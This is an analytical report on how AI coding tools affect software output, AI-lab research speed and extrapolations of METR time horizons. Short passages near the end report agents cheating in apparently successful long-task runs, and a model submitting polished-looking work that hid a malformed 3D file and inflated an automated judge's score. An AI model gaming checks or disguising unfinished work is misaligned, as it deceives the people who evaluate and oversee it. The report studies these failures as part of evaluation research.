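How much of the gain in coding carries through to releases depends heavily on how coding is measured. The 30% gain in releases is a sixth of the gain in commits and about a fiftieth of the gain in lines of code. Autocomplete added about 10% to releases, and newer agents that work alongside a person added another 20%.

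Amdahl's law gives a similar answer. If coding became 17 times faster but the whole process only 1.3 times faster, coding must have been about a quarter of the work, the bottom of Bain's range. The match may be partly luck, because developers can put any number of changes into one release and lines of code are a poor measure of speed. Demirer and colleagues use a more flexible formula, but their estimates also imply that more AI output can't easily replace people's effort in the later steps.

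They also looked at whether anyone used the extra software. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, with a smaller rise on Google Play and little change on SourceForge, an older site for open-source programs. Total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise on any of the four, and a growing share of new apps had almost no users. Either the additional apps are poor or people haven't discovered them yet, and the data don't show which.

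The study leaves out most of the software that companies write for their own staff or for business customers. It also misses the gain when a developer puts three features into a release that used to contain one, so it may understate the growth in finished work. Chen and Stratton counted issues, which should capture that kind of gain, and they also found that finished work grew much less than code.

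### Throughput and instability

DORA, a research programme at Google, surveys technology workers every year about how quickly their teams deliver changes (throughput) and how often those changes fail and need urgent repair (instability). In its 2024 survey, each 25% increase in AI adoption came with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% lower stability, according to *The bottleneck AI coding assistants moved rather than removed*. DORA blamed the size of the changes, since AI makes it easy to write a lot of code and large changes are riskier to release.

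A year later, DORA's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) found that the link with throughput had reversed. Teams using more AI delivered more, but their changes still failed more often. DORA interprets this as a sign that teams have adapted to the speed but their testing and release systems have not yet done so. The survey drew nearly 5,000 responses, but it relies on people's own accounts of their teams, and METR's first trial showed how wrong developers can be about their own speed.

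In a follow-up report on the financial return from AI, published in May 2026, DORA assumes that the share of changes that fail rises from 5% to 6%. A team that also releases 30% more changes would go from 5 failures in every 100 releases to 7.8 in 130, or 56% more failures to repair.

Some reported figures are much more alarming. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026) attributes to the DORA report a 242% rise in incidents per pull request and a rise of nearly 60% in incidents per month. These numbers are hard to reconcile if they describe the same teams, because together they would mean that pull requests had fallen by more than half. *Agentic Code Review* gives a nearly identical figure for incidents per pull request, 242.7%, based on data from a company that sells tools in this market, so both figures probably come from the same measurement. The increase is consistent with DORA's surveys,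 but its reported size deserves little weight.

More recent data suggest that stability may be improving while delivery still lags. CircleCI, which sells automated code testing, analysed more than 22 million test runs from August 2026. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (2026), published in its newsletter, Confident Commit, reported that daily activity since the first quarter had grown by 40% on feature branches, where engineers develop changes, and by 17% on the main branch, where finished changes go. Tests on the main branch were passing more often after a five-year low, and teams were repairing failures sooner, but CircleCI concluded that most teams still weren't shipping any faster. Test runs measure finished work only indirectly, and CircleCI profits from the view that testing is the problem, but the gap between the two growth rates is similar to the one Chen and Stratton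 found.

### Firms that have reorganised

Demirer attributes the low pass-through to ways of working that firms designed before AI, Eastwood reports in the MIT Sloan article. He and colleagues point out that the large investments in computers from the 1970s to the 1990s raised productivity only where firms also changed their workflows, trained people and let them make more decisions. DORA's May report expects something similar with AI. It describes a dip in productivity in the first one to three months before output climbs, according to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026).

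Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees said the most valuable uses often involved redesigning roles and workplaces. However, they are Anthropic's customers, and the interviews don't measure how much more software the companies finished.

Jellyfish compared its own developers who used an AI reviewer with those who didn't between January and March 2026. The 18 users averaged 38.2 pull requests each, and the 54 others averaged 18.4. The users' pull requests were about a fifth the size of the others', yet they took a median of 17.8 hours to finish, compared with 5.5. The users still had to wait for human reviewers, and Jellyfish attributed the longer time to more changes competing for those reviewers' attention. Developers chose whether to use the tool, so the most productive ones may have been the most interested in it.

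Evidence on whether well-run teams gain more is mixed. *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) mainly concludes that AI is an amplifier, helping organisations that already work well and worsening the troubles of others. *Agentic Code Review*, by contrast, reports from its vendor data that teams with mature engineering practices saw the same jump in unreviewed and faulty changes as everyone else, because the code arrived faster than any process could handle.

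A firm's old code may hold it back as much as its old habits do. At the company He and colleagues studied, the gains were concentrated in codebases started since 2022 and barely appeared in older ones, although both used the same tools and rules. New companies might therefore turn much more of their coding gains into finished software than banks or airlines do. But reorganising around agents doesn't remove the bottleneck, as Anthropic found with human review. O'Reilly's *Coding Was Never a Bottleneck* reports that Fiona Fung, an engineering director for Claude Code, also named verification and security as bottlenecks in a June 2026 talk.

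All of these results predate the strongest current agents. DORA's last annual survey is from 2025, He and colleagues' data end in April 2026, and the data in even the November version of Chen and Stratton's paper end in August. Better models may since have shortened the review queue by producing drafts that need fewer corrections, or lengthened it by producing more drafts. He and colleagues found no clear extra gain for AI users after any of the three major model releases they covered, the last being Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's pilot suggests that the next generation of models did speed up individual work, but nobody has yet measured that generation's effect on finished software across firms.

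Chen and Stratton used their model to simulate the next five years under two assumptions about code review. If review keeps improving at its current pace, firms' software output rises by 57.8% by 2031, or a little under 10% a year, and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding, output rises by 341.4%, or about 35% a year. Woodruff worries that the difference will tempt executives to make review look faster, by approving more changes automatically or setting targets for time to merge.

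## How much have AI companies sped up their own work?

If AI is transforming software work anywhere, it should be at the companies that build the models, where staff use new models before customers do and need little persuading to try them. A small effect there would be strong evidence against the predicted pace, but a large one is harder to interpret because these companies sell the tools and choose which figures to publish. Anthropic has published detailed figures on its own engineers, which Tom's Hardware noted were self-reported, unaudited, and released days after the company filed to go public. In the autumn of 2026, though, Anthropic also let METR examine its internal data.

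### Eight times as much code

By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The amount had been flat for the company's first four years. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code itself instead of suggesting snippets for engineers to paste. It rose faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer.

Anthropic doesn't present the eightfold growth in lines of code as an eightfold gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Some of the growth is work that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API (the interface through which other programs use its models) by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic would hardly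 have assigned someone to it for that long, so the fixes made the API more reliable but didn't save four years of labour.

Anthropic also tracks how often Claude completes the tasks its staff give it. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. In one such task, a routine upgrade had begun crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and a little text about the incident. In about two hours, Claude found the obscure debugging setting responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix, work that Anthropic says would normally take two to three days.

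A Claude model scores each session and counts it as a success if the agent clearly did the job without the user correcting it, so mistakes the user missed could pass as successes. People also hand over different tasks as they come to trust a tool, which could raise or lower the success rate. Still, neither problem easily explains a rise of 50 percentage points in six months.

Anthropic's figures rise most steeply on a test it repeats with each new model. The model gets code that trains a small AI model and has to speed it up as much as it can without failing any of the original correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it run four times faster. Like the fine-tuning task in METR's pilot, this task suits AI especially well.

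### Staff estimates

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about 4x as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. This wording was meant to exclude extra work like the 800 fixes. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower but found the overall claim plausible. METR's wider survey that spring had medians of 3x for speed and at most 2x for value.

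Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work have risen quickly, although they come from different groups answering different questions. According to a forum post by wunan, the system card (the report a company publishes about a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, gave a median estimate of 2x and a mean above 3x among heavy users. The post quotes Hjalmar Wijk of METR, who suspected that the figures were inflated. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), staff were informally reporting about 12x a year later. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic.

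Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains what the March figure would mean if taken literally. Anthropic would be just as well off if its technical staff had no AI but could do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Its author, Ryan Greenblatt, thought a gain that large was very unlikely.

METR has also criticised how Anthropic uses such surveys. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report cited a staff survey as part of its case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) replied in May that the survey provided little evidence about the risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, the framing was poor, and METR's earlier research had shown how badly people judge AI's effect on their own work. Anthropic had also counted one missing response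 as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of its own tests of the model and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field.

That miscount made AI look less capable, so not all of Anthropic's errors exaggerate what its models can do. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before fully automating it. Outsiders couldn't check the survey, which METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists among the non-public evidence the Risk Report relied on.

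### From lines of code to a researcher's output

The amount of code produced may be a better starting point than people's impressions. In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, calculated what an eightfold rise in code implies for a researcher's total useful output. The conclusions are his own, and some of his colleagues disagree with them.

Kwa treats research as a combination of code and everything else a researcher produces, such as ideas, experiments and written reports. In his simplest model,

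output = code^*β* × other work^(1 − *β*),

where *β* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If the amount of other work stays the same and the amount of code grows by a factor *M*, output grows by *M*^*β*. Kwa assumes that coding took half of a researcher's time, so the uplift is 8^0.5, or 2.83x. METR's example of the engineer who writes documents and pull requests uses the same formula. Amdahl's law would cap the gain at 2x if coding were half the work, but it assumes a fixed list of tasks. In Kwa's model, researchers write more code because it has become cheap, for example by testing five versions of an idea where they would once have tested one.

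How much the extra code is worth depends on how well it can replace other work, which economists measure with the *elasticity of substitution*. At zero, extra code is useless without more of the other work. At high values, a researcher can replace a lot of thinking with code, for example by running every variant of an experiment instead of working out which is most promising. The simple model has an elasticity of 1. Nobody knows the true value for AI research, so Kwa tried a range of values and worked backwards each time from the eightfold rise in code.

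| Elasticity of substitution | How much faster coding must have become | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07x |

The uplift hardly changes because two effects offset each other. If code is of little use without other work, researchers spend less time coding as coding gets faster. Coding must then have become 23 times faster for the amount of code to rise eightfold, and researchers have much more time for everything else. If code can replace other work, researchers code nearly all day and do little else, so a fourfold speedup is enough to produce eight times as much code.

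This stability is partly luck. The two effects cancel almost exactly when code output rises by a factor of about 7.4 (the square of the mathematical constant *e*), and 8 is close to that. If output had risen twentyfold, changing the elasticity from 1 to 2 would have raised the uplift from 4.5x to 6.0x. The method will therefore become less precise if Anthropic's code output keeps growing.

The share of time spent coding matters much more. Kwa used 50%, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he says a fuller analysis should vary it. At 30%, within Bain's range for software projects, an eightfold rise in code gives an uplift of only 1.9x. At the 11% that Microsoft's developers reported, it gives about 1.3x. AI researchers may well spend more of their time coding than Microsoft's developers did, especially if debugging counts, but the uncertainty about this share is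 larger than anything in the table.

### Longer and less useful code

A line of code written in 2026 may also be worth less than one written in 2024. AI probably speeds up throwaway scripts more than the code that an expensive training run depends on. Kwa therefore built a version in which AI helps much less with important code. If low-stakes code used to take up half of coding time, it now takes a 23rd as long, and important code takes a little over a third as long. The uplift is then 2.5x, ranging from 2.3x to 2.7x depending on how much of the old code was low-stakes.

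Wordier code could lower the estimate further. In METR's first trial, ten developers worked both with and without AI, and their changes were about 1.83 times as long with it (confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). If Anthropic's code has grown wordier by the same factor, the real increase is 4.4-fold, and the uplift falls to between 1.8x and 2.1x. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than that. Lines per person rose from 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025 to 8 times by the second quarter of 2026, but AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, and he has heard that the newer models are not much wordier.

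Researchers may also be writing code that hardly helps their research. At METR, people have used agents to diagram a project's task dependencies and to redo a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. Kwa's model already assumes that each extra piece of code helps less than the last, so these projects lower his estimate only if people do more of them than is worth their time. They may well do so, because agents often make coding more fun. Kwa has not measured this effect, and if it is large enough, the uplift would be below 2x.

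The estimate could also be too low, because it assumes that AI doesn't help at all with ideas, writing or analysis. If AI made that work 1.3 times as productive, the simple model's uplift would rise from 2.83x to 3.2x. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5x from coding agents alone.

### Research also needs computing power

Researchers who write code twice as fast still have to wait for their experiments to run. Greenblatt has suggested that the speed of AI research depends on labour and computing power roughly as

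research speed = labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45.

With computing power unchanged, Kwa's 2.83x uplift in labour makes research 1.77 times as fast. An eightfold rise in code thus produces less than a twofold rise in research speed. Chen and Stratton found the same kind of loss between code and finished issues at ordinary firms. Doubling research speed through labour alone would require an uplift of about 3.5x.

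Kwa uses this to explain why Anthropic's own estimate looked so much lower than his. In April 2026, the system card for Mythos Preview put the company's acceleration "well short of" a doubling. A 2.8x uplift for researchers is compatible with that statement, but the 4x that staff reported in March is not, because by Greenblatt's formula it would make research 2.1 times as fast. Either the staff overestimated their uplift or research depends less on labour than the formula assumes.

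### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR measured how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, headcount and AI use, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The benchmark data covered unreleased models, but METR did not have unrestricted access to the models themselves, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

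METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called the estimate highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3x or 3x.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. After October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the same data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

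When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4x. METR suggests that the index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make the company's recent progress look faster than it was, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Models are also approaching the maximum score on many of the benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to see.

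The scores of publicly released models don't clearly show the acceleration on their own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that they could also fit a steady trend with one jump at Mythos, and that the scores of internal models rule this out. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the analysis with public data. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors.)

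METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and said it was withholding confidential information that could help its competitors move faster. The missing material includes estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks. METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

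Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited METR in, and that METR, which is funded by donations, took no payment. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data. It also disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict checked the member's work. METR's earlier criticism of the staff survey is some reason to trust it to disagree with Anthropic, but METR notes that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions.

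### Anthropic's position on the doubling

A doubling also matters under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, which includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic meets the threshold when it sees or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much, and AI's part in the research plausibly explains the difference. Anthropic has a commercial reason to publish impressive figures on code, but it may prefer its figure for overall progress to stay below 2x.

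In its public Risk Report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). Anthropic was less definite in a private version of the report. It put its central estimate just below 2x and called that more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR read the private version and calculated that one of its leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97x. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

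METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models it had in mid-July was low. The review also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing said the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that the company had already met it.

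Expectations outside Anthropic had been lower. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt expected a speedup of 1.15x to 1.3x this year, and that METR's team did not expect much acceleration either. Anthropic's system cards had come closer, with estimates of at least 1.5x in September and about 1.7x later.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Progress could have sped up for reasons other than AI. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Its reasons for the 80% figure are redacted.

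The main dispute concerns computing power for experiments, as distinct from training. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for experiments, because they have more ideas to test. He calculates that if Anthropic did so in proportion to its researchers' speedup, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. Under Greenblatt's formula, labour alone would have to rise 3.5-fold to double research speed, but it would only have to double if computing power for experiments had also doubled beyond its usual growth. One could still credit AI with some of the extra computing power, since faster researchers were the reason to buy it.

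Some of the speedup may also have come from progress getting easier. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, gives the example of reinforcement learning (training models by rewarding successful attempts), which produced quick gains. He also concludes that a shortage of computing power has not yet cancelled out the gains from faster researchers, though it might later.

Cotra works in the other direction, from METR's 2x back to the uplift in researchers' labour it would require, and gets a far larger figure than Kwa. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If algorithms supplied half of past progress and training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so labour is only part of what produces better algorithms. Cotra gives labour and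 computing power equal weight, which means labour has to rise by the square of the speedup in algorithms. Her range of two to three times faster algorithms therefore needs a 4x to 9x uplift. She raises this to perhaps 10x because each further improvement takes more work to find than the last.

An uplift of 10x is close to the 12x that staff informally report, but it is hard to reconcile with the growth in Anthropic's code output. In Kwa's simple model, even a twentyfold rise in code would produce a 10x uplift only if researchers were also doing five times as much of everything else. AI may have improved that other work a great deal since the spring, when Kwa's data end. Alternatively, much of the acceleration may have a different cause, or the 2x estimate of acceleration may be too high. By Greenblatt's formula, an acceleration of 1.4x, METR's figure for all developers, would need an uplift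 of only about 1.8x, near the bottom of Kwa's range.

Even in the high estimates, AI makes researchers much faster but people still direct the research. METR reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon. An AI company can therefore double its rate of progress while people still do its most senior technical work.

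## What do trends in AI capability imply about dates?

Speedup studies measure people working with AI, but dating the later stages of the prediction requires knowing what AI can do alone. Many forecasters start from another METR measurement, the *time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019. If a tech lead's project takes a month and a manager's plan takes a year, extending the trend to those lengths gives a date for each.

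### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, whom it pays to finish self-contained tasks as fast as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task's length is two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

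AI models then attempt the same tasks. In March 2026 METR (2026) described a set of about 230 tasks from about 80 families, with each model making several attempts at each task and each attempt scored as a pass or a fail. Models tend to fail longer tasks more often, and METR fits a logistic curve to that decline. One way to write the curve is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*k*),

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *H* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls with length. Take a model with a 40-hour horizon and, for simplicity, *k* = 1. It passes 80% of ten-hour tasks, half of 40-hour tasks and 19% of 167-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore ten hours.

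A horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do.

### How fast the horizon has grown

Growth in AI time horizons has sped up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and most of the new values fell within its earlier margins of error. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* used the new data to calculate a doubling time of about 3.5 months, or about tenfold growth a year.

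The post expected growth to slow back to a seven-month doubling time in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending a large share of their computing power on reinforcement learning and could no longer scale it up so quickly. This slowdown hadn't happened by METR's latest update, on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the doubling time is about 3.6 months and that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

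The growth surprised even people who follow it closely. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says she predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40. Weeks later, METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and in March she guessed that the longest horizon would be above 100 hours by the end of the year. The working week in METR's November update is at the top of her first range and well below her second guess.

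The measurements have become less reliable as the horizons have grown. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's test set had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. When a model passes most of the longest tasks, there are few failures from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. In May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

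The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), responds to this problem with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. But METR has now mostly estimated the human times instead of measuring them. Few of the tasks need judgement, and Matt Putz, one of Kinniment's co-authors, called such tasks "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

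The doubling time of METR's time horizons is probably more trustworthy than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long humans take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The reanalysis did not test whether METR's better workers tended to get the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could make the doubling time wrong too.

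### From a horizon to a date

Predicting a date from the trend requires today's horizon, the doubling time and the length of the target task. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) counts a working month as 167 hours and a working year as 2,000. Suppose that an engineer's tasks take days, a tech lead's project takes a month and a manager's plan takes a year.

The calculation starts from a time horizon of 16 hours in March 2026, the most that METR's older tasks could reliably measure, and assumes that it doubles every 105 days. Growing from 16 hours to 167 takes log₂(167/16), or about 3.4 doublings, which is 12 months. Reaching 2,000 hours takes about seven doublings, or 24 months. The table repeats the calculation for a lower and a higher start in March, for the figures from METR's November update, and for a return to the older, slower pace.

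| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Month-long task | Year-long task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, March 2026 | 105 days | March 2027 | March 2028 |
| 8.5 hours, March 2026 | 105 days | June 2027 | June 2028 |
| 55 hours, March 2026 | 105 days | September 2026 | September 2027 |
| 40 hours, November 2026 | 3.6 months | July 2027 | July 2028 |
| 40 hours, November 2026 | 7 months | February 2028 | March 2030 |

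If the starting horizon of 40 hours is wrong by a factor of 2.3, the dates move by only about four months. The doubling time matters much more for the longest tasks, where the slower pace delays the dates by more than a year and a half.

METR's November figure also gives a rough check on the first three rows. A horizon of 55 hours in March should have passed 280 hours by 20 November, and one of 16 hours should have reached about 83. Only the 8.5-hour start, which leads to about 44 hours, comes close to a working week. The later dates for each task length now look more likely than the earlier ones, but this doesn't prove that growth has slowed, because the tasks have changed since March and GPT-6 Astra was no longer OpenAI's newest model by late November.

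The July 2027 and July 2028 dates are close to some of the dates that AI executives have given. This agreement adds little support, since forecasts such as *AI 2027* drew on the same chart. The trend's record supports the dates better, since horizons have grown for seven years and the growth has sped up. But *The Customer Is the Builder* describes its own dates, made in the same way, as an extrapolation and not a forecast of when AI will replace products. Inferring from a horizon that AI can do a tech lead's job requires several more assumptions.

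### What a 50% chance is worth

An agent that finishes month-long projects half the time has not automated them. A 50% success rate can be very useful for short coding tasks, because tests quickly show whether the code works and a failed attempt wastes little time. But someone has to review a month's work closely to find out whether it failed, and a failure may have delayed everything that depended on it.

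Rerunning a model's failed attempt at a task doesn't always help. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Rerunning failed attempts would help only on the tasks with mixed results.

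Models reach higher reliability on a given task length later than they reach 50%. With *k* = 1 in the formula above, a model with a 40-hour horizon reaches 98% success only on tasks shorter than about 50 minutes. If the curve keeps its shape, going from 50% to 98% on a month-long task takes 5.6 more doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that adds 20 months and moves the date from July 2027 to about March 2029. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, all very short. It expects those horizons to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons, though commenters on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that Opus 4.6 was much further above the old trend at 50% than at 80%.

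### Clean tasks and messy ones

METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a result a computer can check. METR compares them to work for a new hire or a freelancer who knows nothing about the project. An experienced engineer at the online shop already knows how the refund code works and would do the equivalent job faster, so a 40-hour task from METR's set represents less than a week of that engineer's work.

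METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their scores drop substantially when graders judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) also reports that the agent had cheated in some apparently successful runs on long tasks. METR reviews suspicious runs and corrects the scores, but doing so gets harder as the work gets longer.

The same report also gives the best evidence for the trend. When progress is easy to check, as in rewriting an existing program, finding security flaws or making code faster, agents complete projects that would take experts days or weeks. In one test, agents recreated complex programs without seeing the original code. Cotra thinks agents already had horizons above 100 hours in March on extremely well-specified software tasks. So the trend may understate what AI can do once somebody has written a precise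 description of the goal. Writing such descriptions is a large part of the job for tech leads and product managers.

Data from inside AI companies suggest a much shorter horizon on everyday work. In the week of METR's update, OpenAI said that its models did worse on tasks its own employees gave them than on METR's original set. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared internal figures on real work at OpenAI and Google with extrapolations of METR's chart. At 80% success, he found horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also found that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If the horizon started at 16 minutes and doubled every 3.6 months, agents would reach 80% success on month-long tasks around September 2029. At the slower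 growth Naam found, it would take longer.

A model with an 80% horizon of a few minutes may still complete many much longer tasks. If agents fail mostly because they lack context or the request was impossible, success hardly depends on a task's length and the curve is nearly flat. With *k* = 0.25 in the formula, a model that succeeds at half of 40-hour tasks has an 80% horizon of nine minutes. Naam's figures are therefore strong evidence that agents are unreliable on ordinary requests, including short ones, but weaker evidence about how large a task they can manage. They also cover only two companies. Anthropic has published nothing as detailed, and Naam discusses the objection that its models may be far ahead.

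### Freelance projects from start to finish

The Remote Labor Index avoids the problem of clean tasks by using jobs that clients commissioned. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, developed it with Scale Labs. Agents get a client's brief and files and must produce the finished work, such as a floor plan, an animated advertisement, a data analysis or a web app. Human judges compare the result with what a paid professional delivered. The main score is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good.

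The best agent scored 2.5% when the index launched. Less than a year later, Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for its Fable 5, so the top score has risen sixfold. Some of the rise comes from a better setup, which gave the newer models up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised drafts until it accepted them. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two. These scores don't include newer models such as Fable 5.2.

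The growth can't be extrapolated to a date the way METR's can. Another sixfold rise would bring the score to about 95%, but nothing suggests that the remaining projects are as easy as the ones AI has already done. Fable 5 still failed to match the professional on more than five projects in six, at a time when METR's older coding tasks could barely measure the best models.

The index also directly tests whether longer work is harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety compared models' success rates with the time people took to complete the projects, and found that the rates were flat or rose slightly with length. For example, models still can't transcribe music, which a professional does quickly, but they can produce digital art in minutes that takes a person hours. The Center for AI Safety accepts that length predicts difficulty in fields like coding, so the result doesn't undermine METR's trend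 for code. But it is evidence against extending that trend to the parts of a tech lead's or manager's job that aren't coding.

Automatic grading failed here too. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it until its scores matched human scores on older models. On newer models its scores were far too high. It gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, while human graders gave it 6.25%. One of GPT-5.5's submissions included an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the 3D model itself was malformed, which could be seen only by opening the 3D file. A trend based on automatic checks could overstate progress in the same way if newer models get better at making their work look finished.

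The research group Epoch AI got a similar result when it tested six models on its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, although two of them led its index of benchmark scores.

### Is a year of management one long task?

The conversion to dates assumes that more senior work is simply longer work, so that a manager's work is an engineer's work multiplied by a few hundred. This doesn't fit METR's definition of a task well. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because people could divide them up and solve them separately. Much of a manager's year is likewise separate conversations and decisions, many of them short. They are hard because goals conflict and results take months to appear, and extending a horizon to 2,000 hours doesn't measure either difficulty.

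Even within METR's tasks, difficulty doesn't rise evenly with length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks between about two and 30 minutes long were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows yet whether there is another easy stretch or a hard one between a week and a year, because hardly any tasks of that length have reliable measurements of how long they take humans.

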